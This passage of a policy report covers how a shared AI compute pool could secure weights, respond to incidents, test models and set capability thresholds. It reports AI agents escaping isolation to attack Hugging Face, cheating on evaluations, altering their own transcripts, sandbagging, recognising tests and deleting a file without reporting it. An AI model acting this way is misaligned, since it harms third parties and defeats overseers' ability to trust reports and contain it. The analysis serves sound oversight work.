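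A pool can manage without most of them because it owns its machines. Its scheduler already refuses any job without a clearance, which has much the same effect as requiring several governments' signatures. The members then have to trust the scheduler, so two safety-body employees from different countries should approve every change to its software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach for a treaty between rival states, relying on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips until tamper-resistant mechanisms exist.

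### Who holds the logs

Monitoring creates a risk of espionage. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered the structure and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as power draw. Their own detector remained almost as accurate when they kept only one in 256 samples, so a pool has little reason to store very detailed recordings. The people who investigate flags are also a risk. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable research idea.

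CERN's computing grid binds all its sites to common policies on logging and on handling records of individual users' jobs, which WLCG's *Security Contacts* lists. A compute pool needs similar policies and a neutral keeper for the logs. In the example pool:

- The safety body would hold the logs. The operator's staff could add records but not change or delete them.
- A second encrypted copy would sit in a member country other than the host, so that the host could not quietly alter or seize the only one.
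- Opening a project's detailed records would take two employees from different countries, and the project's leader would learn who had looked and why, but only later, because an investigation may concern that person.
- Member governments would receive findings about a project but not the records themselves.
- The safety body would keep detailed readings for 90 days, which takes about 5.6 terabytes, and summaries for two years after the project ends.

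### Protecting weights by level

The American research organisation RAND (2024) defines five security levels for model weights, based on the attackers each is meant to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures | Use in the example pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | Not enough for unpublished models |
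| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers | Tiers 1 and 2 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Very few people and programs with access, approval by several people | Tier 3 |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | Restricted models |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | No such models accepted |

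RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and warn that nobody can add the necessary buildings and hardware at short notice. The example pool should decline any model that needs SL5. It should also apply SL4's storage and output limits to Tier 3 projects from the first day, without waiting for a worrying test result.

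An output limit is a simple way to greatly slow the theft of a model. At one megabit per second, copying out the 200-gigabyte example model would take more than 18 days instead of a few minutes. The same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for researchers questioning the model. A thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size and need less than five days, so staff must still watch for steady outgoing traffic. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they hinder legitimate users.

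Sharing machines makes all of this harder. RAND's measures assume one organisation that can choose its staff and restrict its software. In a pool, thousands of people from different employers run newly written code on machines that share storage, a network and a scheduler. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only tested and digitally signed code on systems that hold the most sensitive weights, which would slow most research teams badly. Their design also keeps each protected area within one building and requires anything above the area's output limit to leave on encrypted drives, which would make it nearly impossible to spread a run over a federation's sites.

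The example pool could set aside 2,000 accelerators with their own network and storage for restricted work. Training the 100-billion-weight model there would take about 88 days, compared with 17 on half of the pool. For a large run, staff could move more racks into the protected area, wiping them and checking their firmware before and after. The staff there would come from eight countries, and careless vetting by one country could admit a spy, so nobody should enter alone or only with people from their own country.

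### The July 2026 break-in

A model under test can also attack from inside. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of cybersecurity tests. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had managed to communicate through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

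The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them unsolvable tasks. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The exact figures are less certain than the overall findings because three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading.

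OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. The company had switched off safeguards for the test. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses in production would have identified the activity as unsafe.

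ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the models also reached customers' environments on other AI infrastructure services. In a compute pool, the nearest targets would be other tenants' data and weights. Testing a member's model in the pool could also lead to an attack on a hospital in a country with no connection to the project.

Classifying workloads would not have helped, because agents attacking a website use the chips for inference, as the approved test did. The example pool should instead give each dangerous test its own machines and its own copies of shared services, with no route to the internet or to other jobs. When a test requires a model that does not refuse requests, the outside monitoring should stay on. The whole test should pause if agents that are supposed to be separate make any contact.

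These precautions may not be enough. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). The pool should therefore prepare for an agent to escape.

### Stopping a job and telling those affected

A pool can adapt the incident rules used by Europe's shared research computing sites. EGI, the federation that links many of these sites, says they must report a suspected incident within four hours (*How to report a security incident*). The checklist from IRIS (2021), a British research computing network, gives staff four hours to suspend affected virtual machines and a day to isolate physical machines.

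A federation can also use a central list to block a user at every site. *Emergency Suspension List* (Brillault, 2016) describes one at CERN that passes through national servers to each site. EGI warned its members that, at the 2013 default settings, a suspension could take up to 12 hours to reach every service. A user could remove a model's refusals in about a ninth of that time. EGI's security team also promises to respond within four hours only during working hours, which would not cover a weekend attack like the one on Hugging Face.

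A compute pool needs staff on duty at all times and much shorter deadlines:

| Deadline | Action in the example pool | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Suspend the job, cut its connections, freeze its accounts and files | Duty officer of the safety body, or the director |
| 1 hour | Warn tenants whose data or machines may be affected | Duty officer |
| 4 hours | Tell all eight members' security contacts and any outside victim | Safety body |
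| 24 hours | Send the early warning that EU cybersecurity law requires for significant incidents | Pool's company |
| 72 hours | Confirm the stop or let it lapse | Three of the safety body's five members |
| 1 month | Send a full report to members and affected organisations | Safety body |

Staff should warn outsiders before they are sure of the cause. Tom's Hardware notes that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not publicly name its models as the source until 21 July, ten days after the attack. An early warning may be wrong, but it lets a victim change passwords and save evidence.

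A stop must also preserve evidence. *Report Security Incident*, guidance from the British particle physics collaboration GridPP, tells staff not to reboot or power off an affected machine, because that erases its memory. The pool should save the memory, the latest weights, the network records and the agents' complete transcripts. The transcripts altered in July show why the pool must keep a copy where the job could never reach it. Investigators should treat this material as confidential, since it may include innocent users' work.

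Stopping the whole pool would idle about €960,000 of computing time a day, so staff should isolate one section where they can and reopen unaffected projects first. The suspended project should wait until three of the safety body's members are satisfied that:

- investigators know which models, accounts and machines took part;
- staff have closed the route they used and replaced exposed passwords;
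- the team has corrected the cause and repeated the test safely at a small scale.

METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. The project can resume sooner, under tighter limits, if the safety body understands the misbehaviour well enough to contain it.

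If the safety body was running the test itself, its members would be judging their own mistake, so the outside assessor who reviews the body's work should investigate and publish an opinion before the members vote on a restart.

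## Testing models during and after training

A compute pool's logs record how much arithmetic a job performed, but not what the resulting model can do, so the safety body has to test the model. It needs to do this without leaving the machines idle or placing too much trust in a good result.

### Four kinds of test

The quickest way to test a model is with a set of questions, which testers can repeat on every saved version. In April 2025 SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. But a model that can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to guide a beginner through it.

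Hands-on tasks measure what a model can do with tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre designed Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

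Neither method measures how much a model adds to what a person could do with a search engine. Measuring that requires a trial with a control group. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave some of 153 laboratory novices access to AI models and the rest only the internet. Over eight weeks, all of them attempted tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

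Trials are slow, and control groups are becoming harder to recruit. METR redesigned its experiment on programmers' productivity in February 2026 because wider use of AI had skewed who took part.

Other tests look for tendencies, such as deceiving or cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on cyber tasks in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system within set rules. A language model acting as a monitor read the record of each attempt and flagged actions that broke the rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the scoring software. When a configuration error made one task impossible, the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

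### Fitting the tests into an allocation

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to lighter tests at "trigger points" during development, which they can define by training compute, development stage or time. They must also complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market. The chapter covers only models with systemic risk, so it would not normally apply to the 100-billion-weight model or to one that a university trains purely for science. A pool can write a similar sequence into its contracts.

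In the example pool, a Tier 3 project, the kind that gets the closest review, would go through these stages:

| Stage | Tests | What the team may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Application | None yet; the team and the safety body agree on a test plan | Wait for clearance |
| 25, 50 and 75 percent of planned compute | Question sets and short hands-on tasks on a saved copy, two days each | Continue training |
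| End of training | Full test, up to ten working days | Study the model on isolated machines |
| After fine-tuning or a new tool | The relevant tests again, one to five days | Keep using the version that passed |

Tier 2 projects would need only the question sets and a few short tasks at the end of training, and Tier 1 projects would need no tests.

The testing plan should name the abilities testers will look for, the tools they will give the model, the number of attempts and the result that would pause the run. Both sides should agree on that result in advance, because a team that has already used €8 million of computing time will be tempted to explain away a bad score.

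For the 100-billion-weight model, which takes seventeen days to train on half of the pool, the checks would come about every four days. Partly trained models follow instructions poorly, so testers would first fine-tune the copy for a few dozen GPU-hours. Training would advance by about 11 percent during each two-day check, which is tolerable because the weights cannot leave the pool in the meantime. A sudden jump in scores between two checks should lead to a longer test before training continues.

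The full test comes before any wider use of the model. If the model will work as an agent with outside connections, the test should also come before the project's own team uses it, since the July 2026 break-in began inside a developer's own tests. OpenAI describes a "blocking" evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before internal use, meaning that the result can delay use by the company's own staff.

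Testers should remove a model's refusals before measuring its dangerous abilities, as AISI did, because anyone who obtains the weights can cheaply do the same. If the weights will stay on the pool's servers, testers should also measure how well the safeguards work. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one security firm's tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 2.9 percent chance of success. If attempts were independent, a user who made 50 would have a 77 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

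Some changes to a finished model call for a new test. Gomes lists retesting after modification as one remedy for fine-tuning that removes safeguards. If the pool has already tested a version without refusals, removing them later doesn't change its estimate of the model's abilities, but fine-tuning that teaches new skills does. The example pool could repeat the full test whenever a team uses more than 1 percent of the original training compute, or about 42,000 GPU-hours for the 100-billion-weight model. DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 took only about 5 percent of V3's training compute. After smaller changes, the pool would repeat the question sets and the tasks that the model had come closest to solving.

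New tools can matter as much as new training. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an online critique, argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from "harnesses", the software through which a model reads files, runs programs and checks its own work. A model that passed a safety test in January with a simple harness could therefore fail it in June with the same weights and a better harness. The safety body should repeat its tests on restricted models whenever a clearly better harness appears.

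### What testing costs

If the whole example pool stood idle for a two-week test, it would lose:

- Computing time: 20,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 14 days = 6.7 million GPU-hours.
- Arithmetic: 6.7 million × 1.44 × 10^18 = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly a full 10^25 FLOP training run.
- Value at €2 per GPU-hour: €13.4 million, almost twice the safety body's yearly budget.

The pool could not afford even one such pause a year, so tests have to run beside other work. A copy of the 100-billion-weight model needs about four H100s, which makes this easy. A thorough set of tests for that model might require:

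| Test | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks during training | 3 × 50 accelerators × 48 hours | 7,200 |
| Hands-on tasks | 40 tasks × 50 attempts × 3 hours × 4 accelerators | 24,000 |
| Behaviour tests | 25 scenarios × 50 attempts × 30 minutes × 4 accelerators | 2,500 |
| Question sets and fine-tuned copies | Estimate | 500 |
| Total | | 34,200 |

That is 0.8 percent of the computing time used to train the model and is worth about €68,000. On 200 accelerators, the full test at the end would run for less than six days, leaving the rest of the ten working days for staff to read the results. If all 100 of the year's Tier 3 projects needed this much testing, it would take 3.4 million GPU-hours, or 2 percent of the pool's capacity.

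Staff time is the tighter limit. Each full test produces more than 3,000 records, and some last for hours. Software can screen all of them, but people should read every apparent success and a sample of the failures. If preparation, reading and reporting take 240 hours per project, 100 projects would occupy 15 full-time staff. The safety body can afford 45 staff. Identity checks and risk reviews already take about 12 of them, and the duty officers have to cover nights and weekends.

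Trials with human volunteers are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model. The eight owners could pay for one trial a year, using the strongest model that anyone can download, and use the result to judge which test scores are concerning.

### Who should run the tests

A developer knows its own model best and can test it every day. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card (2026)*, for example, covers biological, chemical and cyber capabilities as well as the ability to improve AI systems. But a developer also benefits from tests that are easy to pass. In a compute pool, many developers will be university groups that lack the staff and expertise to build serious tests.

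The facility's own testers have the weights on their machines, so a developer cannot delay or restrict their access. They can also give every project the same tests, which makes the results comparable. But they could not build all of these tests alone. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber test that AISI had expected to remain unsolved by models for some time.

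National AI security institutes can afford such projects and consult intelligence agencies about real attackers. However, each answers to a single government, so it may be tempted to go easy on a laboratory that its own ministers support, or to look too closely at a rival's.

Outside evaluators bring specialist skills and do not answer to any government. *Irregular's Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security company, describes attacks on real software with no planted flaws. On challenges that Irregular labels hard, the model's success rate was 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges. But evaluators need income and access. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). AI companies provide METR with access and computing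 credits.

The EU Code of Practice generally calls for independent outside evaluation as well as the developer's own. It makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe, and for developers that search early but cannot find a qualified evaluator.

In the example pool, the developer would run the checks during training while the safety body's staff watched. The safety body would run the full test, with tasks from the institutes of at least two countries other than the project's sponsor. An outside evaluator would repeat one in five of the year's full tests. The safety body would choose which ones, and should do so at random except for any model close to a limit.

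### Joint testing by national institutes

The institutes already have some practice working together through their network, which has held three joint exercises. The network has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led the first joint testing exercise, which *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes as a proof of concept. They tested one openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. In the second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris the following February, members examined how results change with the language of the test and how well AI systems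 grade answers compared with people.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, comes closest to what a pool needs because it tested agents. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

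The agents behaved safely far less often than chatbots did in the previous exercise. AISI reports a pass rate of about 40 percent in English, slightly better than in other languages overall. The best rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other, while the best rate in the earlier exercise was around 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A pool with eight member countries should still test agents in its members' languages, because the English results did not hold in every language.

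These exercises compared methods. No release decision depended on them, and no project was waiting for the result. A pool would have to finish testing within ten days and under pressure from a sponsor. Its members' institutes should therefore rehearse on an openly available model before the pool opens, using the tasks, limits and report form they will use later.

### How far to trust a good result

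If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, testers can rule out a true success rate above roughly 6 percent with the usual 95 percent confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. A model with a 6 percent success rate would fail 50 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). An attacker who could run that model 20 times would have a 71 percent chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row. For the three-hour tasks in the example pool, that means 3,600 GPU-hours per task instead of 600, which is reasonable for the two or three most dangerous abilities.

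The calculation also assumes good elicitation, meaning that testers got the best performance they could out of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on an earlier cyber range and that success was still rising at that limit. An attacker with more money could therefore do better than the test suggests. The safety body should report how success rises with the token budget and treat a rate that is still rising at the limit as a warning.

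Some models can tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or deliberately underperform.

*METR's Progress Report June-August 2025* describes one way to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not doing so. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and they could also fail on purpose without mentioning it. Because a pool holds the model's weights, its testers can also fine-tune a copy on a few correct solutions. If the copy's score jumps,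 the first result was too low.

Cheating usually distorts results the other way, by making a model look more capable than it is. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent finds the answer using information it would not have in real use. AISI's staff read records by hand to remove such cases from their published results. They cannot simply ask the model whether it cheated, because models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

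Gray Swan's December 2026 figures show how much models differ. The test puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and the agent did not report the deletion.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
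| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Differences between neighbouring scores mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. A low score on ordinary office tasks is still weak evidence of how a model will behave on a hard cyber test, where an agent may have no honest way to succeed. AISI found no clear link between capability and the rate of cheating, so a pool cannot assume that its smaller models cheat less.

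Human reviewers and AI monitors both miss some cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses software to count how often a model takes them. The method cannot count shortcuts that nobody planted, but a pool could use it to check how many cases its own monitor misses.

Tests of single agents can also miss how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent copied it. If a project will run many agents together, testers should test them together and delete any cheats they find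 from the shared files.

### Why the measurements are getting worse

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and an update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities a model needs for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

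A shortage of long tasks is one reason estimates of model capabilities are uncertain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's time-horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite contained few very long tasks, and researchers had often guessed how long a person would take instead of timing one. Adding new tasks helps, but a suite that suits today's models may be too easy within a year.

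The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Irregular's difficulty labels have a similar problem, since GPT-6 Astra did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones.

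Work without a checkable answer is even harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A pool therefore cannot yet leave test design to AI.

For these reasons, the example pool should pause a run when the model can do specific tasks, such as breaking into a defended network, rather than when its time horizon passes a particular number of hours. It should replace a task once most new models can do it. The safety body could spend €700,000 a year, a tenth of its budget, on new tests and trade them with national institutes.

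### When testers disagree

Suppose the institute of the country that pays 30 percent tests a model from its own national laboratory and records no successes in 50 attempts. Testers from another member country give the model the same task and record six successes in 50. Equivalent tests would produce a gap that large less than 3 percent of the time, so it probably comes from differences in the tools, instructions or token budget. With only ten attempts each, scores of three and six would be much weaker evidence that the tests differed, because equivalent tests would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

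When two testing teams disagree about whether a model has an ability, they should first exchange their setups and full records, then run each other's tests. If either team recorded a success without cheating or setup error, that result should stand, however often the other team failed. One valid success proves that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers used poor tools. If the teams still disagree after five working days, a tester from a third country should examine the disputed records and report to the safety body, and governments should not vote on the result.

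### Who may see hazardous results

A detailed test report could contain a working cyberattack or advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. Even from a score alone, a government would learn which model its intelligence service might want. But if the safety body kept everything secret, the other seven governments would have to trust its findings about the eighth country's laboratory without seeing the evidence.

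METR faced a commercial version of this problem. For *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic showed METR confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but could redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on redacted material, so readers know where evidence is missing, although they cannot check it.

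The example pool could adopt the same rule about declaring redactions but let the safety body, instead of the developer, decide what to remove. All eight governments would learn which tests a model took and whether it reached an agreed limit. The developer and the safety body would see the scores. Records that contain usable attacks or biological methods would stay on isolated machines. Each government could send one vetted specialist to read, but not copy, these records there.

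Flaws that tests uncover in real software need a separate rule, because a government might prefer to keep a flaw secret so its own spies can use it. The safety body should tell the software's maintainers about any such flaw within a day, before any member's specialist reads the test record.

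## Deciding what happens when a model proves dangerous

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but someone has to decide whether its developers may keep training it, use it or publish it. The compute pool should decide in advance which test results lead to a halt and what happens after a halt.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before work on it continues. The large AI companies set their own thresholds in published safety frameworks. The EU Code of Practice lets each developer choose the exact levels but requires them to be measurable and at least one to be above what the model can already do. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table paraphrases specific, dated versions.

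| Document | A model is over the line if it can | Open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 ("critical" cyber level) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | "Many", "hardened" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks, cutting their cost to a tenth or less | "Significantly", and a tenth of what |
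| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | "Significantly help" |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for attackers | "Large-scale", "significantly" |

Vague wording can work inside a company because the same managers write the threshold, commission the tests and interpret the results. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its Astra model had reached the "critical" cyber level and still planned to release it broadly, with the strongest cyber abilities initially limited to trusted testers. This decision may have been sound, since a threshold can call for safeguards without banning a model. But eight governments would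 probably have interpreted the word "hardened" in several ways, depending partly on whose model it was.

A multinational body needs wording that two hostile readers would apply in the same way. The EU Code's phrase about lowering barriers for attackers could become the following rule. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it takes full control of a test network at least once in 300 attempts, under these conditions:

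- Testers have removed the model's refusals and given it the best tools they have.
- Nobody helps the model after the opening instruction.
- The attempts cover three simulated company networks equally. Each has every known flaw repaired and its automatic defences switched on, and the developer has never seen it.
- Each attempt uses at most €100 of computing time.
- Testers from two countries other than the sponsor's have read the record of the successful attempt and found no cheating or setup error.
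- No model that anyone can download has passed the same test.

The full test takes up to 15,000 GPU-hours, or about three days on 200 accelerators, and costs up to €30,000 at €2 per GPU-hour. Three hundred attempts will catch most models with a true success rate of 1 percent, but only about a quarter of those with a rate of 0.1 percent.

The last condition keeps the pool from restricting access to abilities that are already public. But it also raises the threshold as open models improve, which is a concern if those models are doing damage.

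A precise rule is easier to cheat than a vague one. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives ask for rules on model access instead of case-by-case government decisions. But Siméon Campos, an AI company founder, warns in the article that laboratories could game the benchmarks such rules depend on. The test networks should therefore stay secret and change regularly. The safety body should also be able to declare a model over the threshold based on other strong evidence, such as a real attack, if it publishes its reasons.

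### The hold point at ITER

The closest precedent for halting an international project until a regulator agrees to the next stage is a decision about ITER's reactor vessel. France's nuclear regulator, then called ASN and since 2025 ASNR, set several hold points for ITER in its *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013). A hold point is a stage of work that a nuclear operator may not begin without the regulator's agreement. One covered the assembly of the reactor inside the cryostat, the steel chamber that surrounds it. ITER had to apply at least a year ahead and answer a list of questions, including how it would prevent explosions in the vacuum vessel and whether ultrasound could reliably find faults in the vessel.

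ITER applied on 1 February 2021. ASN refused on 25 January 2022, a week before its deadline. ASN's *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022), the three-page letter of refusal, lists seven problems:

- ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the design allowed for.
- Its radiation maps did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive over time.
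- It had not finished designing the radiation shielding, whose weight the building would have to carry.
- It was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could set loose.
- Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight and known defects, such as a gap between the foundation slab and some of its earthquake bearings.
- The model also left out the most extreme earthquake and certain combinations of loads.
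- The first two sections of the vacuum vessel were the wrong shape at the edges, so the planned welding might not work.

ASN asked for a complete new file based on a finished design, and suggested that outside experts join a design review first. It also urged ITER to avoid any hard-to-reverse work on the misshapen sections.

In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, wrote that the refusal had not affected the schedule and that key answers would follow within months. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first section, already fitted with its magnets and heat shield, into the assembly pit. It then found that corrosion was cracking the cooling pipes on the heat shields. According to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*, the section had to come out again. In its report on 2022, ASN criticised a lack of safety culture in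 how ITER had handled some of the manufacturing faults.

Under ASN's 2013 decision, as amended in 2017, assembly starts when the first piece of the reactor is put in place. But Perrier described the forbidden step as welding two sections together, and the regulator has since let ITER place sections in the pit before authorising assembly of the vessel. A gate should specify the exact action it blocks, because the applicant will otherwise tend to choose the narrowest reading.

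The halt's effect on ITER's schedule and budget is hard to isolate because the repairs, the pandemic and a redesign delayed the project at the same time. In a presentation on the project, Becoulet reports that running the magnets at full energy was delayed from 2033 to 2036, and the first use of the final fuel from 2035 to 2039. ITER's management estimated in 2024 that the new plan would add about €5 billion. The refusal probably accounts for little of the delay or added cost, since the faulty parts would have stopped the welding anyway. It may even have saved money, because two sections welded together would have been harder to take apart.

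The hold was still in place after most of the repairs were done. Barabaschi (2025) reports in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* that ITER had submitted one of the two files it needs to get permission to weld and planned to submit the other in 2026. ASNR confirms in its report on 2025 that assembly of the vessel still needed authorisation and that ITER had yet to apply. Other assembly work has continued, and ITER Organization (2026) announced in July that six of the vessel's nine sections were in the pit. ITER plans to weld all nine together once the last is in place, which should be in 2027.

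ITER and its regulator, ASN, have also changed how they deal with uncertainty. ITER will make its safety case in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next, instead of proving at the start that every later phase will be safe. ASN considered this suitable for an experiment but warned of an industrial risk, since ITER might build the machine and then fail to show that its later phases are safe.

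### What carries over to AI

Several features of the ITER case suit a compute pool. The burden of proof was on the applicant, so work could not begin while evidence was missing. The regulator had named the step more than eight years earlier, so nobody could claim that it had invented an obstacle for one project. The regulator stopped an irreversible action and let reversible work continue. The staged safety case also fits AI, because a developer cannot know at the start of a training run what the finished model will be able to do.

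ITER also checks its own work before the regulator, ASNR, does. ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026) describes an independent safety section that inspects the engineers' work and deals with ASNR. A pool could similarly require someone outside the project team to sign a developer's safety plan.

The largest difference is that AI has no settled engineering standards. ASN could compare ITER's expected neutron exposure with a fixed design limit of 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre, and engineers from any member country could repeat the calculation. For AI, no accepted formula converts a test score into an expected number of attacks or deaths. One in 300 is a convenient threshold for break-ins, and other experts might have chosen one in 50 or one in 1,000.

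But nuclear regulation is less settled than it looks from outside. ASNR, France's nuclear regulator, notes that French rules mostly set safety objectives and leave the technical means to the operator. *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (ITER Organization, 2026) reports that in April 2026 ASNR exempted ITER's vessel from French and European pressure-equipment rules because magnetic forces matter more to the design than coolant pressure. A regulator can therefore work without a complete rulebook if it has a clear objective and a way to check the applicant's evidence. A compute pool can write the objective now, but its methods for checking evidence will be weaker than a nuclear regulator's for some years.

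The two cases also differ in how much time the regulator has. ASN had a year to review a machine that would take decades to build and could not be moved, but a model can be obsolete in a year and can be copied out of a building in minutes.

### From a test result to a decision

In the example pool, a result over a threshold would start this procedure:

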